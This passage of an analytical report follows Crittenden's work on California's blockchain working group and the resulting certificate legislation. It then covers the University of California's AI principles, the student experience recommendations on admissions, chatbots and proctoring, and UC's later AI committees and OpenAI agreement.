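The group also suggested limits on the early experiments. It wanted the state, for perhaps five to seven years, to keep official records only on blockchains under its own authority, Techwire's *State Blockchain Report Examines Potential Pilots, Uses for the Technology* reported. This is prudent, but it weakens the case for blockchain, because participants would still depend heavily on the state.

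The group asked the legislature to adopt its definition of blockchain and to amend the health code so that counties could use the technology for birth, death and marriage certificates. It also wanted public bodies to be able to issue identity documents as verifiable credentials, which are digital documents that the holder controls and that others can authenticate by checking the issuer's digital signature. The group saw no need to amend the state's privacy laws. It advised lawmakers to use technology-neutral wording, which is hard to reconcile with writing blockchain into the health code.

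### The sceptics, and Crittenden's doubts

Ten responses to the group's public survey expressed scepticism or warned against a "technology in search of a problem". The group also surveyed state technology staff. Only 23 replied, but 17 of them named implementation, including its expense and the need to train staff, as a main concern.

Crittenden replied in her letter to the legislature that blockchain would have to "demonstrate its superiority to existing technology" and give a clear return on public money before agencies adopted it at any real scale. This standard is stricter and better than the seven questions. The archives pilot had not yet met it, since the group left the cost for later study.

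After a year of leading the inquiry, Crittenden still wondered why blockchain held such a "luster" for the public. Her essay left open whether its impact would equal that of the internet or whether it was a "significant but passing fad" that another kind of database would replace. Her hopes were modest: somewhat better health, more control for consumers and property owners, and less bureaucracy.

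She also credited the report with avoiding "magical thinking". That praise is generous, because one chapter includes a projection that blockchains would store 10 percent of world economic output by 2027, and the chapter on health records contains a promise of "seamless" coordination of patient data across health systems.

### What the state did

In July 2020 Crittenden told Techwire that she was unsure whether the legislature would hold a hearing on the report. The first test of the report's influence came within weeks, with Calderon's Assembly Bill 2004, which would have authorised verifiable credentials for COVID-19 and other medical test results. The working group had endorsed the bill, even though it started with health data, and supporters cited that endorsement in the CalMatters opinion piece *Legislation offers solution to safely store COVID-19 testing data, critical information* (2020).

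The civil liberties groups Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed the bill. In a letter to the state senate, they called it "a blockchain solution in search of a problem" and a step towards national digital identification, and warned of security risks and greater inequality (EFF and ACLU, 2020). EFF also objected that not everyone had a smartphone or access to a test, and that the bill did not limit who could see the results (Privacy International, *EFF opposes California bill to authorize blockchain-based COVID-19 test verification*).

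In its final form, the bill would only have set up another working group to study the idea. Both houses passed it without a vote against, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2004* (2020), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 26 September. He pointed out that the state's testing task force could already consult experts, according to Government Technology's *Privacy, Health Data Bills Destined to Become Law Next Year* (2020).

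The report had more success with birth, death and marriage certificates, although Hertzberg had taken up the issue before the group first met. His 2019 bill, SB 373, was still before the legislature when the group drafted its chapter on these records, *Civic Records* (2020). The bill later died in committee. In February 2021 he introduced SB 689, which at first proposed a new legal definition of blockchain and a later review of whether the report needed updating, and then amended it to authorise blockchain certificates. CITRIS Policy Lab's *California Blockchain Working Group* notes that the official analysis of the bill cited the report and drew on its definition. A senate committee held the bill in May 2021, and it went no further.

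Hertzberg's next attempt, SB 786, became law on 28 September 2022. Since January 2023, county recorders have been able to issue certified copies of these records as verifiable credentials using blockchain, as well as on paper. The definition in the California Legislature's *County birth, death, and marriage records* (2022) closely follows the one in SB 689 and shares the phrase "mathematically verifiable" with the report.

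*What Employers Need to Know as California Passes New Blockchain Law* (Fisher Phillips, 2022) reports that the legislative history of SB 786 discusses the group's recommendation. But in *Sutter County Ready to Offer Electronic Vital Records* (2022), Johnston, the county's clerk-recorder, credited the law to her own advocacy in 2018. The fairest reading is that the report gave an existing campaign arguments and probably some wording, and that the senator behind the bills was a member of the group.

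Certificates, like the archives, probably don't need blockchain. Several public offices issue them, including the State Registrar and local registrars, but anyone who accepts a certificate already relies on the government to vouch for it. In a trial in Washoe County, Nevada, couples received digital marriage certificates within 24 hours instead of seven to ten business days, but the county sent them by email, which may account for most of the improvement. Still, in January 2023 at least 13 California counties planned to issue blockchain certificates that year, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Senate Bill (SB) 786* (2023).

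The same month, the Department of Motor Vehicles was in the final stages of copying its vehicle title database to a blockchain, as Roberts (2023) reported in *California DMV is now on the blockchain*. Ajay Gupta, the department's chief digital officer, said work had started in 2020 but stopped because of the pandemic, according to CryptoNewz's *California DMV to Use Blockchain Technology for Record Keeping*. He hoped to finish within three months and then build digital wallets for owners to hold their titles.

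Vehicle titles suit blockchain better than archives do because dealers, lenders and insurers all have information to add. However, copying the department's database does not by itself let any of them write to it. The project closely resembles one of the pilots the group recommended, but the department had proposed that pilot to the group, so Crittenden and her colleagues can take credit only for encouraging it.

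## Setting rules for AI at the University of California

Crittenden next took part in an inquiry at her own employer, the University of California, which launched a Presidential Working Group on Artificial Intelligence in August 2020, a month after the blockchain group delivered its report. The new group was to advise on how UC should buy, build and monitor AI for its own services, such as hiring and health care, but not on academic AI research. It had 32 members and three chairs: Brandie Nonnecke of the CITRIS Policy Lab, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Alexander Bustamante, the university's chief compliance and audit officer.

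The members interviewed dozens of people across UC and surveyed campus technology chiefs. The UC Presidential Working Group on AI's *Recommendations to Guide the University of California's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021) lists replies from ten campuses, health systems and central offices, but none from Davis, Irvine or San Francisco. Respondents worried most about bias and discrimination. They wanted closer checks before purchases, because UC buys most of its AI from outside companies. They also wanted central guidance that campuses could adapt.

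Four subcommittees studied health, human resources, policing and student experience, areas in which the group thought AI posed a high risk to individual rights. Crittenden co-chaired the student experience subcommittee, and Alexa Koenig, her successor at the Human Rights Center, co-chaired the one on human resources.

### Principles and recommendations

By 2021 companies and governments had at least 170 sets of AI principles to choose from, and the group drew on their common themes. Its own set has eight:

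1. **Appropriateness.** Weigh the benefits, the risks and the needs of the people affected before deciding whether to use AI at all.
2. **Transparency.** Tell people when AI is in use, and let them understand and challenge the results.
3. **Accuracy, reliability and safety.** Make sure a tool works for its purpose throughout its life.
4. **Fairness and non-discrimination.** Look for bias and remedy it.
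5. **Privacy and security.** Protect people and their data.
6. **Human values.** Respect dignity, civil rights and human rights.
7. **Shared benefit and prosperity.** Spread the gains fairly.
8. **Accountability.** Hold UC responsible for the AI it uses.

The group then recommended that UC write the principles into its purchasing and oversight, set up a council on each campus, develop a way to assess the risks of each tool, and list the riskier tools in a public database. The report sets the threshold for the database at more than "moderate" risk to individual rights. Nonnecke, in *UC Develops Principles to Guide Use of AI*, puts it at more than "minimal" risk, which would include many more tools.

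Michael Drake, then UC's president, adopted the principles and recommendations on 6 October 2021, according to the University of California. CITRIS's *UC adopts recommendations for the responsible use of artificial intelligence* gives the date as 18 October.

### The student experience subcommittee

Crittenden co-chaired the group with Liv Hassett, a campus lawyer at Berkeley, and it had five other members. Their chapter does not show who wrote which part, so it is poor evidence of Crittenden's personal opinions. It was only guidance, since the Academic Senate, through which UC faculty help govern the university, is responsible for several of the subjects it covers.

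The subcommittee was cautious but broadly in favour of AI, which it thought might be better than existing practice if it saved time and reduced or exposed human bias.

**Admissions and financial aid.** UC had just received a record 250,000 undergraduate applications. Several campuses had long used statistical models to help review applications, typically a weighted average of school grades, a reader's score for the personal statement, and socioeconomic factors. Staff then adjusted the result by hand. The subcommittee knew of no UC campus that automated the final decision. The admissions criteria were public but the formulas were not, and rejected applicants got no individual explanation.

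Two outside examples should have worried the subcommittee more than they did. The University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE, trained on past admissions decisions, to predict how likely the computer science department was to admit each new graduate applicant. A model trained this way will tend to reproduce the admissions committee's prejudices. GRADE cut reviewing time by at least 74 percent, but the university dropped it after an outcry over bias.

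The other example came from England, which cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that fitted each school's students to the spread of grades the school had achieved in the previous three years. It kept teachers' predictions only for groups of 15 or fewer, so it mostly hurt students in the larger classes common in state schools. The algorithm gave 36 percent of students a lower grade than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual had to back down.

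The subcommittee still advised UC to consider AI for admissions decisions if it increased efficiency and offset human bias. It wanted the training data to represent UC's applicants, and a person to judge anything a model could not, such as what a hard upbringing shows about resilience. It noted that GRADE and the English algorithm were both open to inspection, at least eventually, but that this had not made people trust them. It was undecided on whether UC should publish its own formulas, because doing so might help expensive consultants coach applicants.

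A quick automated decision on financial aid could help a student about to run out of money mid-semester. The subcommittee also suggested using AI to direct aid to the applicants it was most likely to persuade to enrol. This use is more doubtful because the most persuadable applicants aren't necessarily the neediest, although it helps the university fill its places.

**Student success.** Some students accept a place and never arrive, which admissions staff call "summer melt". In one sample of low-income students who planned to attend four-year colleges, about 8 percent never arrived. Personal counselling raised enrolment by 3 to 5 percent and cost $80 to $100 a student, while text messages raised it by 7 percent for about $7.

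Georgia State University said its chatbot, Pounce, answered more than 200,000 questions in the summer of 2016 and cut summer melt by 22 percent, or 324 students. An independent study in North Carolina found smaller gains, with enrolment up by three percentage points and acceptance of financial aid up by eight. The effect was greatest for students who were the first in their families to attend college. A nearby community college had less success with a similar effort, partly because it didn't have the staff to run it and was missing many students' phone numbers.

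The subcommittee supported such tools, provided that students could opt out, switch off intrusive features such as location tracking, and ask UC to correct or delete their data.

Demand for mental health counselling had outgrown what many campuses could afford. The subcommittee cited research in which a chatbot called Tess reduced symptoms of depression by 28 percent and anxiety by 18 percent on average. It also described a Dartmouth study that used phone data from 48 students over ten weeks to track their mental health and academic performance. The subcommittee set firmer conditions for mental health than for any other area, requiring that students give full consent, clinicians help vet the tools, and chatbots be able to pass students on to a human. It also said that AI should not replace clinicians in diagnosing conditions or prescribing treatment.

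Gradescope, which four Berkeley researchers developed while working as teaching assistants, groups similar answers so instructors can mark them in batches. The subcommittee accepted automated grading if instructors told students about it and students could challenge the result. A tool that neither instructors nor students understood would undermine UC's appeals process, because students can't effectively contest a decision that the instructor can't explain.

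### Automated proctoring

The same problem is worse when a student is accused of cheating because of software. Most UC campuses tried remote proctoring during the pandemic, and some of the products used AI. Irvine, Davis and UCLA offered Respondus Monitor, which has students record themselves by webcam during the exam and then flags events that look suspicious for the instructor to review.

The subcommittee warned that facial recognition may fail on students of colour, especially women, and has discriminated against Asian students whose features differ from most faces in the training images. It added that software that analyses typing may also treat behaviour connected with a disability as a sign of cheating. Both problems are mainly failures of fairness, the fourth principle, though a student who cannot find out why the software flagged them also has a complaint about transparency.

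In July 2021 advocacy groups urged schools to ban remote proctoring. Instead of calling for a ban, the subcommittee said instructors should consider whether a class needed the software at all, warn students, and let them challenge the outcome. It said UC should adopt a student-facing tool only if the university knew enough about the training data and the tool's record in practice to be sure that it would not treat students differently by race or disability.

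That last condition is the best part of the remedy because it puts the burden on the seller before anyone takes an exam. Other parts are weaker. The subcommittee told teachers and students to hold vendors accountable if the software flagged some groups more often than others, but an instructor who has only a few flags can't see such a pattern. The university would have to collect results from many courses to detect one.

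The subcommittee also suggested protecting privacy by running the AI on the student's own computer and sending video to a human only when the software flagged something suspicious. This would spare most students from being watched by a stranger. But if the software misreads darker faces, students with darker skin would lose their privacy most often.

Crittenden returned to the subject under her own name in 2025, writing in *Onramps to AI for higher ed* that some proctoring services using facial recognition "are not trained well for non-Caucasian faces" and that accusations of cheating can erode trust in the classroom. She did not propose a ban either. She repeated the subcommittee's concern about race without new evidence, so her comment shows that she still thought the problem unsolved, but not how common it was by then.

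### Crittenden's own views

The article first appeared in CXOTech Magazine, and UC Tech News posted it on 12 June 2025. CITRIS's *Crittenden offers AI insights to higher ed tech execs* describes it as guidance for university technology executives. Crittenden thought AI could help universities predict enrolment, answer students' questions, spot those who were struggling, and manage energy use and maintenance. She wanted "flexible policies" that would keep these uses beneficial, effective and safe.

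She was harsher about software that claims to detect AI-written work, calling it "notoriously flawed" because it returns many false positives and probably misses real cases. She gave no error rates, and products differ, so her criticism doesn't establish how reliable any particular detector is. But even rare false positives matter. Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by AI, and a detector catches 80 percent of those while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the honest ones. It will flag 40 essays correctly and 19 wrongly, so almost a third of the accusations will be false.

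She has shown more confidence that hiring managers can spot generated text, but an applicant has even less chance of appealing a manager's hunch.

Above all, she wanted vendors' products to be explainable, meaning that people can follow how they reach their results. She argued that public universities owe the public an account of their decisions and should therefore set criteria for suppliers that require the highest level of explainability, and rely less on "black box" systems. This makes sense for admissions or discipline, but it is harder to apply to chatbots, because the large neural networks behind them are among the least explainable kinds of AI. Excluding every black box would rule out most of the AI that students and staff now use, so the criterion works better if it depends on what the tool decides.

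She also did not think universities could leave the checking to outside auditors. Audits can sometimes verify a tool's accuracy, she wrote, but the field is new and has many "questionably qualified entrants". Her position leaves a gap, because few universities could thoroughly test every product themselves. The working group's answer was to make vendors document their training data and to develop a shared risk assessment for all campuses, which would at least spread the work.

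On privacy, Crittenden stressed the legal protection of student records and the danger of cyberattacks, including AI-driven phishing. She also wanted AI literacy courses for employees and students. She called fears about AI replacing jobs "not entirely unfounded", but thought workers who learned to use it would become more competitive.

Her position on hiring is less clear. In the earlier UC Tech News interview, she warned against algorithmic hiring because of its opaque methods, biased data and "untested and unaudited" scores. In 2025 she said AI could help with performance management and workforce planning, but warned that bias could have real consequences for the people judged. The two positions are compatible if a manager makes the decision and treats the software as one source of advice. But she had also objected to over-reliance on scores, and a busy manager may approve whatever the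 software suggests.

The risks in these statements are mostly ones a university administrator could do something about: bias, false accusations, unexplained decisions, leaks of personal data, cyberattacks and lost jobs.

### The AI Council and its survey

UC set up a standing AI Council to carry out the working group's recommendations. According to the University of California's *AI Communities*, the council promotes the principles through training and outreach, develops risk assessments, and encourages campuses and fields such as health to form their own councils. Bustamante and Alex Bui, a UCLA professor, now co-chair the council. Crittenden is a member, and a University of California page includes her among the biographies for its subcommittee on knowledge, skills and awareness. In February 2024 she chaired UC's first Academic Congress on AI, a two-day meeting at UCLA that included an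 update from the council, according to UC Tech News' *Key takeaways and summary report of the 2024 UC Academic Congress*.

A different subcommittee, which did not include Crittenden, sent a short survey to faculty and other employees in March 2024 to find out what AI the university was using. The UC AI Council's *Report of the Subcommittee on Transparency* (2024) records 264 responses, with at least one from every UC location. Half of the respondents said their unit used AI, and they described 205 uses. The most developed uses were in health, while those in teaching were mostly experimental.

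The subcommittee then looked for "high impact" uses. These were sensitive uses, such as admissions, employment, clinical care or student discipline, in which AI recommended or made a decision that could significantly affect a person or the university's resources. A use also counted if someone might act on inaccurate or biased output with similar consequences. The members identified 57 entries that might qualify, including grading tools and software that flags possible plagiarism. They couldn't follow up on all of them, and some turned out not to qualify.

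As with the California Report Card, the respondents were volunteers, so the figures can't show what share of UC's departments used AI. Some employees had also already heard about too many AI surveys. The most revealing limitation was that people feared the council, which had members from the legal and compliance offices, would use their answers to audit them, or that the answers would become public under California's records law. The subcommittee therefore avoided asking for details that could identify a respondent. That probably made the answers more honest, but it also made the risky uses harder to trace afterwards. A public database would need the same details that people were reluctant to give.

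Many respondents added, without being asked, that they had an "urgent" or "immediate" need for policy guidance. Drake had adopted the principles two and a half years earlier.

### New committees and a purchase

In December 2025 the Academic Council, which acts for the UC Academic Senate, unanimously endorsed the faculty's own principles for AI in teaching, research, admissions and data. The Senate sent them to the campuses in January as the *Report of the Academic Senate Workgroup on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

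James Milliken, Drake's successor, meanwhile created an AI Steering Committee. University of California's *AI Steering Committee Members* lists Crittenden, who also kept her seat on the AI Council. The committee's purpose is broader and more commercial than the working group's. University of California's *UC AI Leadership Initiative*, which contains the committee's charge, includes a commitment to build on the AI principles and create a "Trusted AI" standard. Under the charge, the committee should also favour projects with a significant return on investment, through savings and new revenue. These aims can conflict, for example when the cheapest way to supervise an exam is an automated proctor.

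The committee first met in June 2026. Attendees agreed to keep human connection central, give every campus access to AI tools, and start with basic AI literacy, according to *Members of the UC AI Steering Committee*, a notice from ACTION, an AI security institute at Santa Barbara. The Daily Bruin's *UC introduces AI Buddy Program for staff amid learning, privacy concerns* (2026) reported that in July UC's central office began pairing staff with different levels of AI expertise to meet once or twice a week and teach each other. The programme is a modest version of the staff training that Crittenden had recommended.

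None of these bodies had produced binding rules by the autumn. In September, Farzan's *CSU went all-in on AI* (2026) reported that UC had no mandatory AI protocols. This supports the common objection that principles change little without enforcement. The eighth principle states that UC should be accountable but does not specify to whom or with what penalty. The university still lists documenting its riskier tools among the council's aims. In October, the University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) called the rollout of AI a series of "chaotic technology experiments" and argued that faculty should govern its use.

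UC can reply that it kept the arrangement loose partly on purpose, since campuses had asked for flexibility. It can also point to the standing council, to training and risk assessment guidance, and to AI committees on several campuses, including one at UCLA that builds on the working group's recommendations. These show that the principles led to some activity, but not that they led anyone to reject or withdraw a harmful tool.

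Contracts are a better answer because they are enforceable. UC Procurement's *OpenAI* (2024) announced a systemwide agreement that requires UC to give users of OpenAI's products a set of terms. If UC's buyers were also required to apply the student experience subcommittee's test, and to refuse any tool without adequate evidence about bias, the fairness principle would have force.

On 19 November 2026, UC announced a much larger purchase, a one-year, $1.2 million agreement with OpenAI starting on 1 December. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the agreement would give all students and faculty full access to ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities. UC argued that people were already using AI, that access was uneven among students, and that negotiated terms would protect their data. The Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower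 costs* (2026) noted that instructors could still decide whether to use AI in their courses.

Those arguments fit the principles on privacy and shared benefit quite well, but the process fits poorly with the first principle, which calls for careful evaluation of the needs and priorities of those affected. Susannah Scott, chair of the Academic Council, had written to Milliken about the proposal in October. She said the Senate learned of the final decision one hour before the announcement, and that faculty who disagreed about the deal itself were "united in our concern about the decision-making process". Crittenden's seats on the AI Council and the Steering Committee do not show that she had any say in the decision.
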